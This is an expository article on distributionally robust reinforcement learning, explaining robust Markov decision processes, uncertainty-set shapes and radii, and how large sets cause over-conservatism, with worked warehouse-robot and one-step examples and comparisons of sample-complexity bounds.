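# Over-conservatism in distributionally robust reinforcement learning: the size of the uncertainty set and its cost in performance

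## Robust Markov decision processes and the uncertainty set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Much of this learning happens in a simulator or another system where data are plentiful (the source environment), but the program will eventually work elsewhere (the target environment). Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is one way to address the mismatch. It defines a set of possible environments around the source and looks for the behaviour that performs best in the worst environment of the set.

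An uncertainty set wide enough to include a distant target environment also includes many environments that will never occur, and a policy that guards against all of them may perform poorly in the target. Researchers call this over-conservatism, and they disagree about the remedy. Some accept the large set, while others would restrict it to probable environments, change its shape, or centre it on data from the target. All of these approaches start from the robust Markov decision process.

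### A robot in a simulator

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition kernel, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

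For example, a delivery robot that learns in a simulated warehouse must get from a fork to a loading dock, where it earns a reward of 100 and the task ends. A steep ramp leads there in one step. In the simulator, the robot gets up the ramp with probability 0.95 and topples with probability 0.05, and toppling ends the task with no reward. A flat corridor leads to the dock in two steps and never fails.

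The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The value function assigns to each state the expected sum of discounted rewards, or expected return, that a policy earns from that state onwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return from the fork is $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 85.5$ by the ramp and $0.9^2 \times 100 = 81$ by the corridor, so the best policy for the simulator takes the ramp.

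In larger problems nobody can compare whole routes by hand, and the usual tool is the Bellman equation, which the optimal value function $V$ satisfies at every state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $P$ the transition kernel and $s'$ the next state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so 44 passes cut it at least a hundredfold when $\gamma = 0.9$.

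The whole calculation depends on the 0.95. If the real ramp is more slippery than the simulated one, the policy may perform badly, and solving the Bellman equation will not reveal this. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) motivates robust methods by this gap between simulation and reality, since a policy learned in an idealised environment can fail catastrophically after small changes.

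### The worst case over a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, also known as an ambiguity set. Usually the set is a ball. It has a centre $P^0$ (the nominal model, here the simulator's kernel) and contains every kernel whose distance from the centre is at most a radius $\sigma$. The robust value of a policy is the lowest expected return it can get from any kernel in the set, and the robust policy is the one with the highest robust value. With $R(\pi, P)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, the problem is

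$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the robust problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the transition kernel that gives that policy its lowest return. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum over the uncertainty set.

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and the best policy may have to remember the past. These difficulties arise because the set can link the uncertainty in different states. Suppose that one unknown quantity, the slipperiness of the floor, affects both the ramp and a later stretch where the robot pushes a pallet. A slippery floor makes the ramp harder but the pushing easier, so the adversary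 cannot make both worse at once. The worst case for the whole route is therefore milder than the worst cases of its parts combined, and it cannot be computed one state at a time.

Rectangular uncertainty sets make the adversary's choices in different states independent. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set of allowed next-state distributions, and the adversary may combine any choice at one pair with any choice at another. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes this property as a form of independence in which the adversary's current choice does not limit its later ones. An s-rectangular set is a little looser, since actions in the same state can share a limit, but different states remain independent. In one common version, described in the slides of Wiesemann's talk *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, the adversary has a fixed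 budget at each state for moving the distributions away from their nominal values, and divides it among the actions. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random, because a deterministic policy would let the adversary use the entire budget on one action.

For an (s,a)-rectangular set the optimal robust value function satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big\}$$

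The only change is the minimum inside the braces. It can go there because the adversary's choice at the current state-action pair affects where the robot lands next but not the adversary's options at other pairs. The return from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the adversary can first make every later state as bad as possible, treat those values as fixed, and then choose the distribution that gives the lowest expected value. Value iteration works as before, with the same contraction factor $\gamma$ at each pass.

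In the fork example, suppose the ramp has a radius of 0.1 in total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions). The radius can differ between state-action pairs, and the corridor has a radius of zero because the designer trusts it. The worst distribution for the ramp moves 0.1 of probability from "dock" to "toppled". The robot then arrives with probability 0.85, so the ramp is worth 76.5. The corridor is still worth 81, so the robust policy takes it.

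With thousands of states the inner minimum looks expensive, since it ranges over whole probability distributions. For total variation, Chi and colleagues give an equivalent form that searches over a single number $\alpha$:

$$\min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') V(s') = \max_{\alpha} \Big\{ \sum_{s'} P^0(s' \mid s,a)\, [V(s')]_\alpha - \sigma \big( \alpha - \min_{s'} [V(s')]_\alpha \big) \Big\}$$

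where $[V]_\alpha$ is the value function with everything above $\alpha$ cut down to $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ runs between the lowest and highest values. For the ramp the best choice is $\alpha = 100$, which gives $95 - 0.1 \times 100 = 85$, the same answer as moving the probability by hand.

Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact set, the recursion gives the right answer for every reward function, starting point and discount factor only if the convex hull of the set (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is s-rectangular. Anyone who uses a set that ties states together therefore has to give up the general recursion and look for special structure.

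### Measuring distance between kernels

The radius of an uncertainty set is defined only relative to a distance, and most papers use one of four. For each distance, $p$ is a candidate distribution over next states and $p^0$ is the distribution at the centre of the uncertainty set.

- Total variation (TV): $\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} |p(s') - p^0(s')|$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A TV ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability anywhere, even to states the source never reaches.
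- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log \big( p(s')/p^0(s') \big)$. It is infinite when $p$ gives probability to a state that $p^0$ rules out, so a KL ball contains no such distribution.
- Chi-squared: $\sum_{s'} (p(s') - p^0(s'))^2 / p^0(s')$. It shares that exclusion and is steep for rare outcomes. Adding 0.01 to an outcome of probability 0.001 contributes 0.1 to the distance; adding it to an outcome of probability 0.5 contributes 0.0002.
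- Wasserstein distance: the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability further costs more. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another. The designer must say how far apart two states are, and the distance stays informative when the distributions do not overlap.

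Comparing radii from different papers therefore requires care. Even for total variation, Wiesemann omits the factor of one half, so the ball around the ramp above would have radius 0.2 in that notation.

### Sampling error and environment shift

Robust Markov decision processes use an uncertainty set to account for sampling error and environment shift. Sampling error is the difference between a transition kernel and its estimate from finite data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Environment shift is the difference between the source and target kernels, and more source data cannot remove it.

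Suppose the robot's 0.95 probability was estimated from 200 simulated attempts at the ramp. The standard error is about 0.015, and 20,000 attempts would reduce it to about 0.0015. But if the real ramp is wet and the simulated one is dry, more simulated attempts only give a more precise estimate of the probability for a dry ramp.

Robust Markov decision processes grew out of the first problem, errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces them to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, and the modern theory dates from the early 2000s. Iyengar observed that practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical data and then ignored the errors, at the risk of serious losses in performance. Iyengar proposed building the uncertainty set from a statistical confidence region around the estimate. The paper, published in a journal as Iyengar (2005), also proved that rectangularity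 makes the robust Bellman equation valid. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) independently used KL bounds to describe the estimation error and found that the robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one. Their fuller treatment, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), was also motivated by inaccurate estimates of the transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) used a recorded history of states and actions to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$, then looked for the policy with the best worst case over that region. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann,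 2026) still describes the set as coming from historical data.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* used the phrase "distributionally robust" for a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level, which together define a family of probability distributions over the unknown parameters. In reinforcement learning, the phrase now usually refers to a simple ball around a kernel.

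The ball also accounts for the difference between the source and target kernels. In the setting of Chi and colleagues, the learner estimates the centre from samples of the source kernel, but the radius is a fixed part of the problem. It does not depend on the number of samples, because it represents how far the target may lie from the source.

Wiesemann similarly separates two sources of error and illustrates them on the cart-pole task, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A policy computed on a fine grid of 50,625 states kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds a run. A coarser grid of 10,000 states, which introduces a modelling error that more data cannot fix, cut the time to 2.45 seconds. Estimation error cut it to 4.68 seconds. Robust policies raised both times to just under 16 seconds, about half the original. This is one small task, and a coarse grid only loosely resembles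 environment shift, but the results show that the same method can help with either kind of error.

The choice of radius depends on whether the uncertainty set guards against sampling error or environment shift. A confidence region for sampling error shrinks onto the true kernel as the history grows, provided that the data keep covering every state and action, so the caution it causes is temporary. Source data cannot supply the radius for environment shift. It has to come from a guess, from data gathered in the target environment, or from side information, meaning prior knowledge that limits how the target kernel can differ from the source kernel. The resulting caution can be permanent. An argument that small sets are enough may therefore be right about sampling error but not apply to environment shift.

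### Lost return and pessimistic forecasts

If the target kernel lies inside the set, the robust policy's expected return in the target is at least its robust value. Grand-Clément gives a statistical version as an exercise. If the set is built from random data and contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\beta$, the policy achieves at least its robust value with at least the same probability. If the target kernel lies outside the set, the expected return can fall below the robust value. For example, a robot that takes the ramp with a robust value of 76.5 will earn only 72 on average if the real ramp topples it one time in five.

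The floor is often far below what the policy actually earns, and it is tempting to call that gap over-conservatism. The term here has a narrower meaning: return lost in the target because the policy guards against environments that do not occur. Write $P^T$ for the target kernel, $\pi^T$ for the best policy there and $\pi^R$ for the robust policy. Then

$$R(\pi^T, P^T) - \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi^R, P) = \underbrace{R(\pi^T, P^T) - R(\pi^R, P^T)}_{\text{lost return}} + \underbrace{R(\pi^R, P^T) - \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi^R, P)}_{\text{pessimism of the forecast}}$$

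Only the first term measures lost return. If the real ramp topples the robot with probability 0.06, close to the simulator's figure, the ramp is worth 84.6 in the target. The robust policy takes the corridor and earns 81, so it loses 3.6 even though its forecast of 81 was exactly right. If the corridor were one step longer, it would be worth only 72.9, and the robust policy would take the ramp, whose worst case is 76.5. The forecast would then be 8.1 too low, but the robot would lose nothing, because a fully informed robot would also take the ramp.

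A low robust value is weak evidence of over-conservatism, which can also occur when the robust value is high. Detecting it requires running the policy in the target environment, or a stand-in for it, and comparing its performance with a baseline. The natural baseline is the best policy for the target environment, but that is usually unknown, so experimenters often use a policy trained only in the source environment. Some of the shortfall may still have another cause, such as a badly estimated centre of the uncertainty set or a target environment that lies outside the set.

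## Why a larger radius makes the policy more cautious

A ball of radius 0.2 contains every kernel in the ball of radius 0.1 around the same centre. The minimum over a larger collection cannot be higher, so for any policy $\pi$ and any two radii $\sigma_1 \le \sigma_2$,

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{\sigma_2}} R(\pi, P) \;\le\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{\sigma_1}} R(\pi, P)$$

The inequality holds for every policy, including the best one at the larger radius, so the robust value cannot rise as the radius grows. In the warehouse example, if only the ramp is uncertain, its worst case is worth $0.9\,(95 - 100\sigma)$ and the corridor is always worth 81. The robust value therefore falls from 85.5 to 81 as the ramp's radius $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 0.05, then stays at 81 because the robot switches to the corridor.

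The policy changes because a larger radius lowers the worst-case value of some actions more than others. The shape of the set determines which actions lose most. If every action lost the same amount, their ranking and the policy would stay the same, so nesting does not explain the change.

### The worst case under total variation

Let $p^0$, the next-state distribution for one state-action pair, be the centre of the ball, and let the values $V$ of the next states be fixed. A total variation radius of $\sigma$ lets the adversary move a total probability of $\sigma$ between next states. Moving probability from state $s'$ to the worst state lowers the policy's expected next-state value by $V(s') - V_{\min}$ per unit moved. The adversary therefore takes probability from the most valuable next state first, then from the second most valuable when that runs out, and so on until it has moved $\sigma$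 in total. It moves all of this probability to the least valuable state, even if the action never leads there in the source.

Write $T_\sigma$ for the average value of the outcomes that the adversary removes, which are the best $\sigma$ share of the distribution. Then

$$\min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') \;=\; \sum_{s'} p^0(s')V(s') - \sigma\,(T_\sigma - V_{\min}) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p^0(s')V(s') - \sigma\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$$

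Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2, and the radius is 0.1. The adversary moves all 0.05 from the best state and another 0.05 from the middle one to the worst state. This lowers the expected value by $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, from 5 to 4.2. The simpler bound on the right gives 4.0.

The bound also follows from the formula with the single number $\alpha$, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) restates. The worst case is the maximum of that formula over all $\alpha$, so its value at $\alpha = V_{\max}$, which is the mean minus $\sigma(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$, is a lower bound on the worst case. In the example, the maximum is 4.2, at $\alpha = 6$.

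The bound is exact whenever the action reaches the best state with probability at least $\sigma$. If every action in every state did this, all of them would lose the same amount and the robust policy would be the best policy for the source. The robust policy is more cautious because some actions reach the best state less often, so losses can differ between actions. An action with some very good outcomes has a high $T_\sigma$ and loses a lot for each unit of radius, while an action with middling outcomes loses less.

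### How the loss compounds

In a rectangular set the adversary can do this again at every step. Fix a policy $\pi$ and let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values of any two states under that policy. Each step costs at most $\gamma\sigma D$, and adding up the discounted costs of all steps gives

$$V^{\pi,\sigma}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\pi,0}(s) - \frac{\gamma\,\sigma D}{1-\gamma}$$

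where $V^{\pi,\sigma}$ is the robust value at radius $\sigma$ and $V^{\pi,0}$ is the ordinary value in the source.

The total loss in value can be very large. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it breaks. In the source model it never breaks, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is 100. With a radius of $\sigma$, the adversary breaks it with probability $\sigma$ at each step, and its value becomes $1/(1 - \gamma(1-\sigma))$. A radius of 0.01 cuts the value to about 50, and a radius of 0.1 cuts it to about 9. Under the worst-case kernel for the larger radius, 88% of machines break within 20 steps.

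The worst-case kernel is in the set only because the adversary can choose the worst transitions at every step independently. A real target might differ from the source in one place, such as a slippery patch of floor, but a rectangular ball large enough to include that target also includes an environment where every patch is slippery.

Compounding also penalises long routes. If every step in the warehouse had a radius of 0.1, including the two along the corridor, the adversary could attack the corridor twice and the ramp only once. The ramp would still be worth 76.5 in the worst case, but the corridor would drop from 81 to 65.6, and the robust policy would go back to the ramp. "Cautious" here means only that the policy limits its exposure to the adversary, and sometimes the least exposed route is a quick one that the source model rates as risky.

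### A distant target that is almost as good

The drawback of a large radius is easiest to see in a problem with one decision. A risky action leads to the state Good, worth 1, with probability 0.9, and otherwise to Bad, worth 0. A safe action always leads to Medium, worth 0.6. In the source, the risky action is better, with an expected value of 0.9.

In the target, the risky action reaches a state called Fine instead of Good, with the same probability of 0.9. Fine is worth 0.9, so the risky action is now worth 0.81. This is still well above the safe action's unchanged value of 0.6, so a policy trained in the source without robustness would make the right choice. But the total variation distance between source and target is 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, because 0.9 of the probability has moved to a state that the action never reached before.

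Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, describe this predicament in general terms, for sets with the same radius at every state-action pair. With such a set the adversary moves probability from Good to Bad for the risky action, and from Medium to Bad for the safe one:

$$\text{risky: } 0.9 - \sigma \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } 0.6 - 0.6\,\sigma$$

The risky action loses 1 for each unit of radius and the safe action loses 0.6, so the lines cross at $\sigma = 0.75$.

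| Radius | Risky, worst case | Safe, worst case | Robust choice | Return in the target | Lost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | risky | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | risky | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | tie | 0.81 or 0.60 | 0 or 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.06 | safe | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Only the last radius in the table covers the target, and it reduces the return by 0.21, about a quarter of what was available. The robust policy loses this much because it is optimized against a kernel in which the risky action always fails. No environment in the example has this kernel, but it is exactly as far from the source as the real target is.

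As the radius grows, the robust value declines smoothly, while the lost return stays at zero and then jumps. The returns of trained policies can also stay nearly flat over a range of radii. In an ablation from *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), returns under a large shift hardly changed once the training radius passed 0.2.

A single radius must also be as large as the largest shift at any state-action pair, so one badly modelled action widens the ball around all the others. The safe action's worst case falls to 0.06 even though that action did not shift. Giving each action its own radius would be more accurate but would not help here, because even with a radius of zero for the safe action, the policy switches to it once the risky action's radius exceeds 0.3.

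Moving the centre of the ball to the target kernel helps. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from Fine to Bad, which leaves the risky action with $0.81 - 0.09 = 0.72$. This is still better than the safe action, which keeps 0.54. The simpler bound would give 0.71 for the risky action, because it calculates the loss using the value of Good, a state the action no longer reaches. Moving the centre this way assumes that the designer knows the target kernel, and estimating it takes target data.

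### A shorter horizon in disguise

For one popular set, the effect of the radius on the policy has an exact description. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) built its uncertainty set from the contamination model, an idea from robust statistics. For a share $R$ between 0 and 1, the set contains every distribution of the form

$$(1-R)\,p^0 + R\,q, \qquad q \text{ any distribution over next states}$$

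In the contamination set with $R = 0.1$, the next state follows the source model with probability 0.9, and the adversary picks it with probability 0.1. Every such mixture is within total variation distance $R$ of the source model, so the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius $R$. The larger set gives the adversary more options, so its worst case is at least as bad. The 2021 paper wrongly concludes from the same containment that the total variation set is "less conservative".

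The adversary's best $q$ puts all its probability on the least valuable state. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} P^0(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big\} + \gamma R\, V_{\min}$$

The last term is the same number for every state and action, so it cannot affect the choice of action. To remove it, subtract the constant $k = \gamma R V_{\min} / (1 - \gamma(1-R))$ from the value function and write $W = V - k$. The terms in $k$ cancel, and what remains is

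$$W(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} P^0(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s') \Big\}$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the source, with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ in place of $\gamma$. The same action attains the maximum in both equations, so the robust policy is the best policy for the source model with a lower discount factor. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the equivalence and presents it as a sign that contamination sets have limited use, since lowering the discount factor gives the same policy without an uncertainty set.

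A discount factor of $\gamma$ gives an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. With $R = 0.1$, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the horizon to about 9 steps. A reward 50 steps away is discounted to 61% of its value under the original factor and to 0.3% under the new one.

This kind of caution is therefore a preference for earlier rewards. Offered a reward of 1 now or 2 after 20 steps, a planner with $\gamma = 0.99$ waits, because the delayed reward is worth 1.64. The robust planner values the delayed reward at 0.20 and takes the 1. If the target turns out to be identical to the source, the robust planner has lost 0.64. This loss has to be measured with the original discount factor. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) also says that tests in shifted environments should use the original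 discount factor, because the shorter horizon is a by-product of the robust objective.

In the one-step problem, the risky action is worth $0.9(1-R)$ and the safe action $0.6(1-R)$, so contamination leaves the risky action ahead for every $R$ below 1. But none of these sets contains the target, because every kernel in them gives Good a probability of at least $0.9(1-R)$ and the target gives it zero. The set contains the target only at $R = 1$, when it contains every possible kernel, the discount factor is zero and the policy considers only the immediate reward.

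### A bound for Wasserstein balls

Total variation treats all states as equally far apart, so moving probability from Good to Fine uses as much of the radius as moving it from Good to Bad. Under a Wasserstein distance, the designer can make the first move use less of the radius. If the distance between two states were the difference in their values, the target in the example would be only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ from the source, and a ball of that radius would leave the risky action ahead, 0.81 to 0.51.

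With a Wasserstein ball, the gap between the best return in the target and the robust value grows at most linearly in the radius. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, prove that for every starting state $s$

$$0 \;\le\; V^{T}(s) - V^{\sigma}(s) \;\le\; 2 L_r\, \sigma\, (1+\gamma) \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \sum_{j=0}^{i} L_P^{\,j} \;=\; \frac{2 L_r\, \sigma\, (1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}$$

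Here $V^T$ is the value of the best policy for the target and $V^\sigma$ is the optimal robust value. The theorem covers states in a closed subset of Euclidean space and a compact set of actions, and it needs four assumptions:

- The target kernel lies inside the ball at every state and action.
- The reward is Lipschitz with constant $L_r$, which means that changing the state, action or next state by a distance $d$ changes the reward by at most $L_r d$. If the state space is unbounded and the ball uses the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the reward must also be bounded.
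- The target kernel is Lipschitz with constant $L_P < 1/\gamma$, so that moving the state or action by $d$ moves the next-state distribution by at most $L_P d$.
- The centre varies continuously with the state and action. If the reward is unbounded, the centre must be Lipschitz too, and the discount factor has to meet a stricter limit.

The formula accounts for the effect of a small displacement over time. The adversary can shift the next state by $\sigma$ on average, which changes the reward by up to $L_r\sigma$. The displacement then grows or shrinks by a factor of $L_P$ at each later step, and the condition $L_P < 1/\gamma$ ensures that discounting outpaces any growth. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the target and the worst kernel may lie on opposite sides of the centre, up to $2\sigma$ apart. This factor disappears when the target is the centre.

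The middle term of the inequality is the sum of the lost return and the pessimism of the forecast. Neither part can be negative when the target is in the uncertainty set, so the bound on their sum also limits the lost return, but it does not determine how much each part contributes.

The bound is often too large to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, $L_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, no gap can exceed 100. If the next state does not depend on the current one ($L_P = 0$), the bound is $398\sigma$, which passes 100 at a radius of about 0.25. If displacements do not shrink from step to step ($L_P = 1$), it is $39{,}800\sigma$ and passes 100 at a radius of 0.0025. The theorem is therefore informative for small shifts but of little use for the large ones that cause over-conservatism.

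An earlier paper by Neufeld and Sester (2022), *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, extends the bound to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the continuity conditions hold automatically. The bound still requires the target to lie in the ball and $\gamma L_P$ to be below 1.

A small coin game in the same paper shows the policy becoming more cautious as the radius grows. A player sees how many of ten tossed coins came up heads, then either bets 1 dollar that the next toss will have more heads, bets 1 dollar that it will have fewer, or sits out. A tie loses the bet. The ball is centred on the distribution for ten fair coins, and the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their number of heads. A policy trained without robustness bets in ten of the eleven states, sitting out only at five heads. The robust policy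 bets in six states at a radius of 0.5, in four at a radius of 1, and in none at a radius of 2.

The policy trained with a radius of 2 refuses to bet even in the most favourable states. After a toss with no heads, a bet on more heads wins with probability 1,023 in 1,024 if the coins are fair. But a radius of 2 lets the adversary put 0.52 of the probability on another toss with no heads, which is a tie, so the bet's worst-case value is negative. Ten identical coins with a moderate bias would land with no heads far less often. Yet a designer who wants to cover coins that land heads 30% of the time needs a radius of 2, because the average number of heads falls from 5 to 3. The policy trained with that radius earned nothing against those coins, whereas the policies trained with radii of 0.5 and 1 made money.

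### Targets that no Kullback–Leibler ball contains

With total variation and Wasserstein distances, a designer can always include the target by making the radius large enough. This can fail with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite whenever the target can reach a next state that the source never reaches. In the one-step example, the risky action leads to Fine with probability 0.9 in the target and 0 in the source, so no finite Kullback–Leibler radius includes the target.

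The ball still makes the policy more cautious as it grows. The safe action always leads to Medium in the source, so every kernel in a Kullback–Leibler ball leads to Medium too, and the safe action keeps its full 0.6 at any radius. The risky action loses value as the adversary moves probability from Good to Bad, and its worst case reaches 0.6 at a radius of

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31$$

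When the radius exceeds 0.31, the robust policy chooses the safe option and loses 0.21 in the target. The target is still outside the uncertainty set, so the designer gets no guarantee in return for this loss. A chi-squared ball has the same problem, with the policy switching to the safe option at a radius of 1.

Adding a tiny probability of Fine to the source makes the divergence finite but does not solve the problem. If the source reaches Fine one time in a million, the target's divergence from the source is about 12.3, while the divergence of certain failure, with all the probability on Bad, is only 2.3. Any ball large enough to include the target therefore also includes certain failure, the worst environment that the example allows.

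Neufeld and Sester point out that the restriction can be an advantage for a designer who is confident about which states are reachable, since the set then leaves out impossible outcomes. They see a difficulty when the centre comes from historical data, because the ball then excludes any value missing from that data. A next state with probability 0.001 is missing from 200 samples about 82% of the time, and a Kullback–Leibler ball around the estimated distribution then excludes it, even if the target is the same as the source.

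### The samples needed to solve the robust problem

The radius also affects how much source data a learner needs. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the number of samples needed to learn a robust policy with the number needed to find a good policy for the source alone. Their learner can draw as many next states as it likes from the source, for any state and action. It estimates the centre from these samples and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. It succeeds if the robust value of its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

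The number of samples needed to learn a robust policy depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. For total variation, Shi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match apart from logarithmic factors, and the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one. For chi-squared, they showed that the robust problem can need many more. Chen and colleagues give sharper chi-squared bounds, with upper and lower bounds that match for very small radii and for radii of about 1 or more.

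| Problem | Samples needed | Relative to the ordinary problem, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | 1 |
| Total variation | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, lower bound | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\dfrac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ | 11 |
| Chi-squared, upper bound | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\dfrac{\max\{\sqrt{\sigma},\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ | 33 |

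The same numerical radius means different things for the two distances, so the table compares how the requirements scale but is not a basis for choosing a set.

Chen and colleagues attribute the need for fewer samples under total variation to a narrower range of values, since values that vary less are easier to estimate to a fixed accuracy. The adversary can always send a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, which lowers the value of even the best state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of the best and worst states can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is about 9, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem.

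Under chi-squared, small errors in the centre can cause much larger errors in the worst-case value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a state worth 0. A learner whose samples contain no failure overestimates the ordinary value by 0.0001. With a chi-squared radius of 1, the adversary can raise the true failure probability from 0.0001 to about 0.0101, but it cannot raise an estimated probability of zero. The learner therefore overestimates the worst-case value by about 0.01, a hundred times its error in the ordinary value. Under total variation, the adversary moves the same amount of probability to the bad state whether it starts from the true or the estimated probabilities, so the error stays at 0.0001.

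*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tightened the upper bound for Kullback–Leibler sets and proved a lower bound that holds at every radius. Earlier lower bounds covered only a limited range of radii.

A larger total variation radius can reduce the number of samples a learner needs while increasing the return it loses in the target. Shi and colleagues write that robustness under total variation comes "almost for free", which is right for the number of samples. All the samples come from the source, and more of them bring the learner closer to the best policy for the chosen set, even if that set was a poor choice. In the one-step example, a learner with unlimited source data and a radius of 0.9 finds the robust policy exactly, takes the safe action, and earns 0.6 in a target where it could have earned 0.81.

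## The case for a set large enough to contain the target

In the one-step example with a radius of 0.9, the robust policy chose the safe action and earned 0.21 less than the risky action would have in a target nearly as good as the source. But a total variation shift of 0.9 could also send the risky action to Bad instead of Good. The risky action would then earn nothing, while the safe action would still earn 0.6. A designer who knows only that the target lies within 0.9 of the source cannot rule out either target.

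The main reason to accept a large set is that if it contains the target, the policy's return there is at least its robust value, whatever form the shift takes. The designer can compute this lower bound before running the policy in the target. Some researchers dispute that the set has to contain the true kernel, but containment is the simplest way to get the guarantee.

### Domain randomisation has no such floor

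The usual alternative is domain randomisation, which trains one policy to maximise its average return over many simulators with randomly varied friction, mass and other properties. It is easy to add to an existing training pipeline, and roboticists use it widely.

An average over simulators is not a lower bound on the return in the target. Suppose that a set of warehouse simulators gives the ramp success probabilities between 0.9 and 1, with an average of 0.95. The average return by the ramp is 85.5, so the policy takes it. If the real probability is 0.7, the ramp earns only 63, and the corridor would have earned 81. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, make the same point about safety costs such as collisions. They prove that, under continuity assumptions, the real expected cost is at most

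$$\text{average simulated cost} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average distance between simulators and reality}$$

where the distance is a Wasserstein distance and $L_C$ limits how quickly the expected future cost changes between nearby states. A policy can therefore meet its cost limit in simulation and break it in reality.

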